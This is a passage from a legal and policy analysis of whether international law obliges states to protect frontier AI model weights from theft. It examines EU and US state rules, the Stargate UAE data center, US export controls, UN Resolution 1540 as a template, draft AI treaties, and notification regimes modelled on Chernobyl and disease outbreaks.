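There is a respectable case that these laws already show diligence. The International Law Commission leaves states free to choose their methods and does not ask them to run companies' security. A developer knows its own systems better than any official, and SB 53 turns its public promises into duties that a court can enforce. Publishing those promises also lets outsiders compare companies and complain about the worst. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow innovation and burden small firms. A strict rule written in 2024 might also already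 require the wrong precautions.

Critics object that a company with weak security can comply by describing it accurately. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaign groups and researchers complained that even Europe's most demanding duties rely on what providers report about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

The critics are right about verification, but having companies describe their own security has some use. The International Law Commission allows companies to assess their own risks, as long as a public authority evaluates the result. SB 53 requires a company to describe its security and follow that description, but it doesn't require anyone in government to decide whether the security is good enough. A careful regulator would make that decision, at least when the model could help someone attack hospitals.

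California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to the framework duty. A company that would save $10 million by delaying a security measure might accept the risk of a fine. The European maximum is large enough to deter such a delay if the company expects the AI Office to find the violation.

| What the ILC benchmark asks | EU | California and New York | US federal law |
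|---|---|---|---|
| Security rules | Yes | Only those a company sets for itself | No general rule |
| Permission in advance | No | No | No |
| Inspection | Powers to demand information, but little direct checking of security | Very little | Voluntary tests of models |
| Enforcement | Large fines and possible withdrawal | Modest fines | None specific to weights |

By this benchmark, Europe has a regulatory framework but has barely begun to apply it, while the United States mostly has disclosure rules. A court would probably excuse a state for not requiring a licence for an ordinary model, because the danger would not justify one. It would be less forgiving if the model were dangerous, especially if no government official had ever checked the company's claims.

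Europe's stronger law applies to American companies, but it does not make up for weaker American law. Due diligence is about a state's own conduct, and the United States neither wrote nor enforces the AI Act. Arguing that a second set of rules would add little would help the United States only for models the act covers, and only if the AI Office were actually checking security at data centers in America. The code also lets companies withhold information from the AI Office where their own country's national security laws require it, so the American government may be the only one with access to all the information.

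### Why a statute does not prove an international duty

Europe, California and New York have all legislated on the security of model weights. These laws show what governments require of companies, but not that the governments believed they owed it to other countries to impose those requirements. On their own, the laws therefore do not establish that states owe each other a duty to keep weights secure.

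A national law that requires developers to secure weights doesn't by itself show that states owe each other a duty to require this. Most countries require drivers to wear seat belts, but that doesn't mean France owes Brazil a duty to make French drivers wear them. Governments pass seat belt laws to protect their own people. The EU's AI Act is similar, since it defines systemic risk partly by a significant impact on the EU market. Other governments may regulate weights to protect trade secrets or keep a technological lead over a rival.

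The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, drew this distinction in the 1927 *Lotus* case. France argued that Turkey had no right to prosecute a foreign sailor over a collision at sea because states had seldom done so. The court answered that restraint could create a custom only if states had held back because they felt obliged to. The same reasoning applies when states act. A hundred statutes on weights would be strong evidence of practice, but a claimant would still have to show that states believed international law required them.

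National statutes can help prove a customary duty. The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law list legislation as a form of state practice and as possible evidence of what states accept as law. A preamble stating that a country was securing weights because it owed this to other states would help a claimant, as would a diplomatic protest against another country for having no such law. There is no sign of either so far, and three or four jurisdictions with such laws are too few to establish a general practice.

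National laws are more useful for deciding how much care a duty would require, if a claimant could establish it in some other way. The International Law Commission treats accepted international standards as a reference point for judging whether a state's measures are suitable. Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy center, suggests the European code may indicate the norms that shape global expectations. If more governments adopted similar rules, a state whose developer had no register of its weights and no alerts for copying them could not easily claim that these precautions were unusual or unaffordable.

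## Weights in Gulf data centers: which state must protect them

OpenAI plans to run its models at Stargate UAE, a data center project in Abu Dhabi. Copies of its weights would then be in the United Arab Emirates (the host state), although the company is incorporated in the United States (the home state). The International Law Commission gives the host state the leading role in preventing harm, but the home state is better placed to require many of the most useful precautions.

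### Who runs Stargate UAE

The presidents of the UAE and the United States attended the unveiling of a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna is developing the site with American partners, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, and Cisco will supply network security, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's official announcement, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025).

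It is unclear whether any models were running there in early December 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry updated on 23 November, still listed the site as under construction, with OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. Epoch AI expected the first 200 megawatts to be working by December, but its latest satellite image was a year old.

OpenAI has not said whether it will store weights on the site. Its announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, describes the site's capacity and gives no security terms. But running a model requires loading its weights, so if the campus serves OpenAI's customers, it will need at least copies of the weights for the models they use. OpenAI could still keep its most capable internal models in the United States.

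Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. His control would make it harder for the UAE to claim that it knew nothing about the company's security, though it does not by itself make G42's lapses acts of the state.

Iran damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026 and named Stargate UAE as a possible target in April. In response, officials expect to spread the project's later phases across the country and may put some buildings underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Concrete and air defenses protect against missiles but do little to stop a dishonest employee from stealing weights. If several sites held weights, the UAE would also have more places to guard.

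### Terms for chips, silence on weights

The published security terms are mostly about chips. G42 says it will keep advanced American chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment", which it developed with guidance from both governments. It promises staff screening, physical and digital access controls, and continuous monitoring. These measures would help protect weights too, but G42's announcement does not mention weights.

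G42 is also testing a system that shows American officials where the chips are and who is using them. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the system tracks every token the cluster processes. Jacob Helberg, a senior US official, described the arrangement as voluntary. The system could reveal that a banned company was renting the chips, but it might miss a theft of weights, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere.

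The binding terms are not public. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Two months later Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, urged the department to publish the requirements, which he called a "vague mandate". The embassy says the two governments' partnership covers the security of AI models as well as chips, but does not specify what either government must do. The unpublished terms may therefore include strict rules for weights or none.

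### Territory comes first

The ILC Prevention Articles probably do not cover weights, because they require physical consequences. If a claimant can establish a duty of prevention from another source, the commentary to the Articles is still the most useful guide to dividing that duty between states.

The International Law Commission calls territorial jurisdiction "the dominant criterion". A state must take preventive measures for any hazardous activity on its territory, and if several states claim jurisdiction over the activity, the claim of the state where it takes place prevails. The UAE therefore could not avoid responsibility by pointing out that an American company owns the weights.

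The Commission recognizes an exception where international law limits a state's power over its own territory. For example, when a foreign ship passes peacefully through coastal waters, the state whose flag it flies has the duty to prevent harm from it. Stargate UAE does not obviously qualify, because nothing published suggests that the UAE has given up authority over the site. But a state can agree to limit its authority over a data center. In 2017, Luxembourg agreed to treat one holding Estonian government records much like an embassy. If the UAE gave the United States similar exclusive rights over a server hall, much of the duty would plausibly pass to the United States.

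A state's jurisdiction can also extend beyond its territory, to any activity that international law authorizes it to regulate. States may generally regulate their own companies abroad, so the United States probably has jurisdiction over how OpenAI stores weights in Abu Dhabi. Where more than one state has jurisdiction, the Commission says that they must comply "individually and, when appropriate, jointly".

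This is consistent with the rule that territory prevails if that rule decides only whose instructions win in a conflict. Suppose American law required OpenAI to send its access logs to Washington and Emirati law forbade it. Emirati law would prevail on Emirati soil, but the United States would still have to take the precautions that Emirati law allowed. The Commission does not say this explicitly, and it warns that its articles do not resolve every conflict of jurisdiction.

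It also doesn't explain when joint action is appropriate. An obvious case is an inspection that neither state can do well alone. American officials know more about the models, but they cannot enter an Emirati building without permission. The UAE already lets US customs officers inspect travelers and enforce American law at a facility in Abu Dhabi. The two governments could agree on a similar arrangement for weights.

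### Three leaks

The table sets out three imaginary leaks from the campus and what each government could have required beforehand.

| Leak | Host state (UAE) | Home state (US) | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang bribes a guard in Abu Dhabi, who lets someone copy a disk | Vetting of guards, searches at the exit | Encryption of stored weights, with the key kept elsewhere | Nothing |
| An engineer in California copies the weights by remote access | A limit on outgoing data | A second person's approval, checks on staff | Nothing |
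| A hacker steals the encryption key from a firm in a third state and already has an encrypted copy | Better protection of the encrypted copy | A key split among several holders | Ordinary cybersecurity rules, and more if it had a warning |

Preventing theft by a **bribed guard** is mainly the UAE's responsibility, because the guard works on its territory and only its officials can search the building or arrest anyone there. If a routine check would have shown that the guard had a record of theft, the UAE would have a poor defense. But the United States could have made the stolen disk almost useless by requiring OpenAI to encrypt the weights. If it had required nothing, it would share the blame, provided it had a duty to regulate OpenAI's storage abroad.

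The United States has the weaker position in the case of the **engineer**. The engineer, the employer and probably the system that grants access are all in California, so a claimant can rely on the duty a state has over its own territory and doesn't need to argue that states must control their companies abroad. Emirati officials would see an authorized account doing something its owner was allowed to do. They could have insisted on limiting outgoing data, but OpenAI decides which employees can reach the weights.

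In the **stolen key** case, the third state may not have known that anything dangerous was on its territory. Storing keys is an ordinary business, and a government would hardly be careless for failing to discover that one of a firm's thousands of keys protected a frontier model. That would change if the United States had told it. The American government could also have required OpenAI to divide the key so that no single theft would be enough. If the encrypted copy came from Abu Dhabi, the UAE would have to explain how the hacker got it.

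In all three cases, the home state could have required a measure that would have stopped the leak or made it harmless. The UAE could have stopped the first leak and perhaps the third, but it could have done much less about the second. Territory is therefore a rather poor guide to which state can protect a file that people in other countries can open. It is a better guide for a chemical warehouse, where whoever controls the building controls most of the danger.

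### Must a home state regulate its companies abroad?

Few lawyers doubt that a state may regulate its own companies' conduct abroad, within limits. They disagree about whether it must.

The clearest authority against a duty is the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. According to their commentary, human rights law generally neither requires nor forbids states to regulate what companies based in their territory do abroad. The host state's sovereignty is a reason not to require it. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without a rule permitting it. It would be unfair to blame the United States for failing to inspect a Gulf data center that its inspectors had no right to enter.

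On the other side, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said in a 2017 general comment that states must take reasonable measures to prevent abuses abroad by companies they can control. The rights it monitors include the right to health, which would help a claimant whose hospitals had closed. But general comments do not bind states, and the United States has never ratified the treaty the committee was interpreting.

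A closer model is a 2015 advisory opinion on fishing from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal said that a coastal state has the primary responsibility for preventing illegal fishing in its waters, but that the state whose flag a fishing boat flies must also take the necessary measures to keep the boat from fishing there illegally. A similar division would suit Stargate UAE, with the host state primarily responsible and the home state still answerable for its own company. However, the tribunal was applying the law of the sea convention, and no treaty gives a state the same duties over its software companies.

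The ICJ went further in its 2007 judgment on genocide, holding that a state's duty to prevent genocide can extend beyond its borders and depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. The United States has a great deal of influence over OpenAI. But the Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention, and it expressly declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent other people's wrongs.

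European human rights law does not settle the matter. Braenden (2023), in *Commentary on Strasbourg Principle no. 29*, noted that the European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case on human rights and cross-border environmental harm. The next year, the Court refused to extend jurisdiction in *Duarte Agostinho*, which makes a broad duty under European human rights law less likely.

A general customary duty to police companies abroad therefore looks unproven. For weights, the dispute over that duty matters mainly when a failure happens wholly in the host state, such as careless hiring of guards. OpenAI's leadership in California can decide which models to send to Abu Dhabi, whether to encrypt them and who may log in, so the United States can regulate those decisions as conduct within its own territory.

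### The American rule on weights

In January 2025 the US government showed that a home state could regulate weights stored abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, created a new control for weights, 4E091, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless their weights were already public.

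Companies needed a license to send such weights abroad, and officials would presume they should refuse it. An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories. According to the legal summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, these companies could receive weights almost anywhere except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. OpenAI could probably have used the exception to hold its own weights in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company, could not have used it because the UAE was not among the 18. If G42 owned the chips that held OpenAI's weights, officials might have had to decide which company was receiving them.

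The rule also attached security conditions to storage in countries with a higher risk of diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that American developers might need to keep models abroad to serve foreign customers well. But it warned that exporting advanced models anywhere, even to an ally, increased the risk of theft.

Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, the day the presidents appeared at the Abu Dhabi campus. That month the government announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. Some of the rule's text still applies to chips. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* reports that companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or arms-embargoed countries still need licenses for advanced chips. It is unclear whether the control on weights is formally still in effect.

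No single rule replaced it. The government first approved chip sales to particular companies, including one to G42 in November 2025. In July 2026 it moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries and named Emirati parties that could receive certain advanced chips without a license, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). It did so partly because the UAE had committed to protect sensitive American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). These measures appear to cover chips, and no published condition is known to replace the 2025 rule's requirements for storing weights.

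The withdrawn rule would be good evidence that the United States government foresaw thefts from foreign data centers and had the means to demand precautions. If weights leaked from Abu Dhabi, a claimant would ask why the government had dropped those precautions. The rule would not prove that the United States owed other countries a duty, because the government justified it on grounds of American national security and foreign policy.

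The United States could answer that its private terms with G42 and OpenAI were just as strict, but it would probably have to disclose them for that defense to help, because judges could not credit it with precautions they had never seen. A court might not hold a refusal to disclose against it. When Britain refused on grounds of secrecy to produce certain naval orders in the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ drew no conclusion from the refusal alone.

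## Resolution 1540 and draft AI treaties: writing the duty down

States could settle whether they owe each other a duty to secure weights by writing one down. The closest model is Resolution 1540, a 2004 order from the UN Security Council that every state pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. With a similar order on weights, a claimant would not have to prove a customary duty. But the countries with the most weights to secure could veto it, and the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 has been short of staff and leadership.

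### What the Council ordered in 2004

President George W. Bush called for such a resolution in a speech to the UN General Assembly in 2003. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the Council's five permanent members then discussed an American draft for months before opening the debate to others. A. Q. Khan's confession in February 2004 heightened fears about private trade in nuclear technology. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April.

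The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it give binding orders when it finds a threat to international peace. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text. Under paragraph 1, states may not support non-state actors who try to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires states to have laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of this, and from attempting, assisting or financing it.

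Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 would be the most useful model for a duty to secure AI weights. It requires states to establish "domestic controls" over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials. States must account for these items, secure them in production, use, storage and transport, and protect them physically. They must also police their borders against trafficking and control exports, with penalties for companies that break the rules. Paragraph 4 set up a committee of all fifteen Council members and called on states to report to it within six months.

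A state that never passes the laws these duties require is in breach even if no terrorist ever obtains a weapon. By contrast, no court has yet found a breach of the customary duty of prevention without material harm.

The resolution is vague about how much care states must take. It requires "appropriate" and "effective" measures, and the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that countries differ over what is appropriate. If a resolution on AI weights copied this wording, a claimant would still have to argue about whether it required SL2 or SL3.

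It is also unclear to whom states owe the duties in Resolution 1540. The resolution does not mention claims between states, and no state is known to have demanded reparation from another for breaching it. But under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state specially affected by the breach of a duty owed to a group of states may bring a claim. A duty that binds every UN member plausibly counts as one owed to a group, and a country attacked with material that another state guarded badly would surely be specially affected. The other state might reply that it answers only to the Security Council.

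### Reports, vacancies and an empty chair

By March 2026, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted a first report to the 1540 Committee and 157 had named a contact point, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The committee's chair said in August 2025 that 48 states had submitted voluntary action plans (United Nations, *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*).

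These figures measure only paperwork, and a state can file a report without having good laws. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) gives a better sign of what has changed in one region. It reports that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have enacted national export control laws. That is progress, but the resolution has required all eleven to have such controls for more than twenty years. The contact points may not help much either. The Stimson Center cites a survey that reached 105 of them and received 34 replies, many from officials who had difficulty with reporting and were unsure of their role.

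The committee has little power to improve matters. The resolution provides for no sanctions, and the committee's experts cannot approach a government about its laws unless that government invites them. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider writing a technical guide for states. The first one, on export controls, appeared in 2025, and a guide to securing weights would be useless if it took that long.

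The Council has extended the committee's mandate to November 2032 and wants a full review of implementation by December 2027, but its members disagree about how the committee should work. The committee failed to adopt a work program for 2025. At the August 2025 briefing, the United States blamed China for this and accused Russia of keeping the experts away from events on sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens. China denied blame, and Russia replied that the committee must stay strictly within its mandate. The committee agreed on a program for 2026, but in March only six of its nine expert posts were filled.

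The 1540 Committee also had no chair, because of a dispute over Iran sanctions. Council members settle the leadership of all their committees as a package, and Russia and China deny that the Iran sanctions committee still exists. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the delay as the longest since the Council began recording these appointments in 1979. With no chair, the United States, as the Council's president for March, had to give the yearly briefing on Resolution 1540. According to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026), the elected members protested in August that the deadlock had lasted eight months.

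States remain bound by the resolution while the committee is stuck. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a British statement to the Council in March 2026, MacNaughtan describes it as the only universal and binding instrument of its kind. But weights would need more active supervision than uranium does, because new models and new ways of stealing them appear every few months. The committee would be a poor choice to supervise them, since it can stall for a year over Iran.

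### Could the existing resolution cover weights?

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes widening Resolution 1540 to cover the effect of AI on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. An AI system currently counts as a "means of delivery" only if it was specially designed to deliver such a weapon. Punzi sees a gap for dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses and would include every frontier model.

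The proposal does not include a duty to guard weights. It also goes rather far, since Punzi discusses the idea that AI-generated disinformation could be a weapon of mass destruction. In 2004 the Council agreed unanimously on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which nearly everybody fears, but it would be very unlikely to agree on deepfakes.

The gap for dual-use technology may also be narrower than Punzi thinks. The resolution's definition of "related materials" includes technology on national control lists that "could be used" to design or produce the weapons, even if it has other purposes. A model that gives real help to people making biological weapons seems to fit. If a state put such a model's weights on its control list, paragraph 3 would arguably oblige it to secure them, and a claimant could rely on that binding written duty without any new resolution.

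This is an inference from the text, and no state is known to have read the resolution this way. It also depends on states putting weights on their control lists. The United States does not enforce its 2025 export control on weights, and China's list of AI technologies is still a draft. Paragraph 6 only calls on states to draw up lists "when necessary", so a state could perhaps avoid the duty by leaving weights off. The argument would help only a country harmed by a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, not one whose hospitals had closed because of a cyberattack.

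Russia would probably resist this reading. At the August 2025 briefing it objected to "artificially introducing" topics such as digital development and information security into the committee's work. Other members were more open. Algeria said that AI had intensified the threat, and South Korea asked whether the template for recording each state's laws, last revised in 2017, still suited new technology.

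Hyuk Kim, a researcher on North Korea and export controls, focuses more on how officials would apply the resolution to AI. He explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that licensing officers usually consider an item, its destination, its stated use and its user. AI makes the first three less informative. When the United States tried to control certain image-analysis software in 2020, companies objected that the criteria merely described a widely used technique. Software can be sent by email, and a customer can use a cloud service without importing any hardware, so the destination is less useful to officers. The stated use is unreliable because a buyer can retrain a civilian model for military purposes.

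That leaves officials to judge the user, but governments rarely agree on whom to distrust beyond well-known terrorist groups. Kim fears that officials would start judging foreign states, although the resolution is aimed at non-state actors. He proposes that governments first agree on how to distinguish states from non-state actors.

Kim's problem matters less for preventing theft than for controlling trade, because encryption works without anyone deciding whether the person trying to break it is a terrorist or a spy. A duty to secure weights would therefore avoid much of this political difficulty, though officials would still have to decide which weights it covered.

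### A resolution on weights, clause by clause

A new resolution could follow the order of Resolution 1540. The clauses in the table outline what it might require, and no government has proposed them.

| Paragraph of 1540 | Equivalent clause on weights | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no support for non-state actors | No state may help a non-state actor steal a dangerous model's weights or run a stolen copy | The likeliest thieves may be states |
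| 2: criminal law | Make it a crime to take, sell or knowingly run stolen weights | Researchers studying a leaked model would need an exception |
| 3(a): account for and secure | Record every copy and protect it against an attacker the resolution describes | Nobody has agreed which models are dangerous |
| 3(b): physical protection | Guard the data centers and control who enters | Few difficulties |
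| 3(c): border controls | Monitor large transfers of data out of a developer's network | Weights do not pass through customs |
| 3(d): export controls | License transfers of weights abroad | Developers serve foreign customers, and some publish their weights |
| 4: reports to a committee | Describe national rules and inspections | Details could help thieves |

The duty to **account for** weights would have to work differently. An inspector who finds less uranium in a store than the records list knows that some is missing. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the records would have to show who had access to each copy and how much data left the network.

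A more basic problem is that states have not agreed on a **list of dangerous models**. The drafters of Resolution 1540 could rely on treaties and control lists that had taken decades to build. A committee could draw up a list for weights, but if it worked like the 1540 Committee, any one member could block a decision by objecting, so the United States or China could keep its own companies' models off the list.

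A threshold based on computing power would be simpler, but it would soon go out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that estimate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about a ninth as many in two years, and a threshold fixed at today's level would miss it. The paper's draft agreement lets the head of a technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approves it. A resolution on weights would need a similar way to update its threshold quickly.

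**Commercial use** makes weights harder to lock away than a weapon, because a developer earns money from a model only while its weights are loaded on working servers, often in several countries. The resolution's phrase "production, use, storage or transport" covers items in use, so an AI version could keep the wording, but the precautions would have to let the service keep running.

The resolution would need an exemption for open release, which the drafters could copy from the European code. A stricter resolution might ban companies from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, so China would have a reason to veto that version.

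Resolution 1540's focus on non-state actors is only a limited obstacle, because paragraph 3(a) requires states to secure materials without specifying against whom, and a clause on weights could do the same. The main choice is how much security to require. If the resolution required SL4 or more, the permanent members would be agreeing to make their own spying harder. SL3 would protect them from criminal gangs without making them give up espionage, so it looks like the most that the Council might accept.

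### Who would vote for it

A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. In 2004 the United States wanted other countries to tighten their controls, and its own were already fairly strict. A resolution on weights would mainly burden the United States and China, while most countries would have little or nothing to secure. Both can veto it, and they would have the most reason to do so. If they did agree, though, a resolution would also bind host states such as the United Arab Emirates, which a bargain between the two would not.

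Other states might object to the Council acting at all. Most of the Council's work concerns particular crises, but Resolution 1540 is a general rule with no end date, and most UN members had no vote on it. India complained in 2004 that the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation" for all other states, and asked who would monitor the monitors.

India's complaint would be harder to answer if the Council passed a resolution on weights. In 2004 most states had already joined treaties on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so the Council could say it was filling gaps in rules they had accepted. No such treaty exists for weights. Four Council members issued a statement on AI and international security in December 2025, but they took no position in it on how to govern AI. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center attributes the statement's careful wording to divisions among UN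 members over whether the Council should have any role in the matter.

However, a resolution on weights would burden most governments less than Resolution 1540 did in 2004. The earlier resolution required poor countries to write export control laws for goods they might never handle. The new one would require almost nothing of a country with no dangerous models on its territory, and would give it some protection. India's objection in principle would still apply, but fewer governments would have a practical reason to support that objection.

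### What the draft AI agreements require

A treaty avoids the complaint about legislating because each state chooses whether to join. Four proposals from 2025 show how one might deal with security. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out a policy for governments, not a treaty, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Haydn Belfield described four possible institutions, including an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and an agreement on advanced chips.

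| Proposal | Who is bound | Security duty | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | States, which must also stop private developers from exceeding training limits | Inspectors may not take data away, and the treaty's technical body must keep its own systems secure | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | States, which would subject developers to audits | Audits of information security above a computing threshold | A network of AI safety institutes could pause development |
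| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Nobody, as a matter of law | Governments should keep weights from terrorists and other rogue actors | No legal penalty, though rivals might sabotage a state that seeks dominance |
| Belfield's institutions | Companies under national law, and states under the chip agreement | Whatever security rules the national system contains | A state without a certified system could not import advanced chips |

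The Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes closest to the duty a claimant would want, because someone outside the company would check its security. A pause would also give the company a strong reason to fix its weaknesses, but it would apply to the developer and would not compensate anyone abroad.

The training clause in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is the better model for binding a state. Each party agrees not to exceed the training limits and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed them. Read literally, this is a duty of result, so a government would be in breach even if a company trained a forbidden model in secret. A clause on the theft of weights should replace "not permit" with a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent it.

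Their draft would not end the need for security either, because it stops larger training runs but lets people keep using current models. It would also create more copies of weights, since a state must, on request, give the technical body the finished model from any large permitted training run. If weights then leaked from this international body, the state of origin could reasonably say that it had only done what the treaty required. This is presumably why the draft gives the body its own security duty.

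Belfield's chip agreement has the most useful penalty, since a state could lose its chip imports for having weak rules, even if nothing had leaked yet. The penalty would work well against a host state in the Gulf that depends on foreign chips. The United States would have much less to fear, because American companies design most of the chips.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that if members of an agreement cannot shut down one another's AI systems, a state might comply mainly to protect its reputation. Violations might lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, but these would do little material harm to a great power. A victim of a leak could still claim reparation under the general law of state responsibility, even if the treaty did not mention reparation.

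A state can usually leave a treaty but not a binding Security Council resolution. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement on AI limits. A government that expected a claim against it might be tempted to leave, but it would still be responsible for its earlier breaches. The Council affirmed this principle for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in Resolution 1887 of 2009.

The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Although none of these is expressly a duty to secure weights, independent checks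 could include a developer's security, and a theft could count as an incident to disclose. The G20 usually issues political commitments, which do not bind states as a treaty does. But its members include the United States, China and the European Union, so even one sentence in the compact about protecting weights from theft would help a claimant show what the main AI powers consider proper care.

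## Chernobyl, stolen nuclear material and disease outbreaks: telling other states

On the morning of 28 April 1986, fallout from Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. A reactor at Chernobyl had exploded in the early hours of 26 April. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after Swedish diplomats had asked about it. With earlier notice, other countries could have taken precautions sooner, such as keeping cows indoors to protect the milk.

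Soon after Chernobyl, governments agreed to tell one another about nuclear accidents. They have similar duties to report stolen nuclear material and disease outbreaks. No known treaty requires states to warn one another about stolen AI weights, but one that did could take most of its terms from these three sets of rules.

### The convention after Chernobyl

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It needed the consent of only three states to take effect and was in force by 27 October.

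The convention covers accidents at private companies as well as at government sites. A state must give notice if radioactive material has escaped, or probably will, and may reach another country in amounts that matter for safety. It must share whatever information it has at the time, even if it does not yet understand the accident, and add to it later. The list of covered activities omits nuclear weapons, although states may report accidents with them voluntarily. A treaty on weights could have a similar gap for models that armed forces hold.

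The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident, but fallout makes accidents hard to hide because any country with detectors can discover one for itself. Stolen weights emit nothing that a neighboring country could measure, so if a government concealed a theft, people abroad might never learn of it.

### A duty to report theft

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is the closest model for weights because it deals with theft. The amended text requires each party to protect civilian nuclear material from theft and to inform others if someone steals it (Centre for International Law, *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2005).

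A theft or a credible threat of one triggers the duty to inform, so nobody has to predict whether the thief will hurt anyone. But the robbed state only has to tell states that "appear to it to be concerned", which leaves the choice to the government with the most reason to be embarrassed. After a theft of weights, that government could truthfully say it did not know whom to tell, since the thief might attack anyone, so a treaty on weights would have to specify who must be told.

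Under the convention, a state that knows of a credible threat to sabotage a nuclear facility in another country must also decide how to inform that country as soon as possible. A similar rule would be valuable for weights, because a foreign intelligence service might see a stolen model for sale before the developer noticed the theft.

### The 24-hour rule

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, require a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event on its territory that may be a "public health emergency of international concern" within 24 hours of assessing it. A revised version took effect for 182 of those states in September 2025, according to WHO's page *International Health Regulations*. The new text appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

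Officials use a decision tool with four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice. If officials know too little to answer the questions, they should still consult WHO.

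The 24-hour deadline runs from the assessment, so a slow assessment postpones it. An annex partly addresses this by requiring states to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

WHO can also act when a government says nothing. It may use unofficial reports and ask the government to respond within 24 hours. If the government turns down WHO's offer to help assess the event, and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows. Before the 2024 amendments, the text used "may" instead of "should".

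| | Nuclear accidents | Stolen nuclear material | Disease outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and affect safety there | Theft, or a credible threat of it | An event that may be an international emergency |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | "As soon as possible" | 24 hours after assessment |
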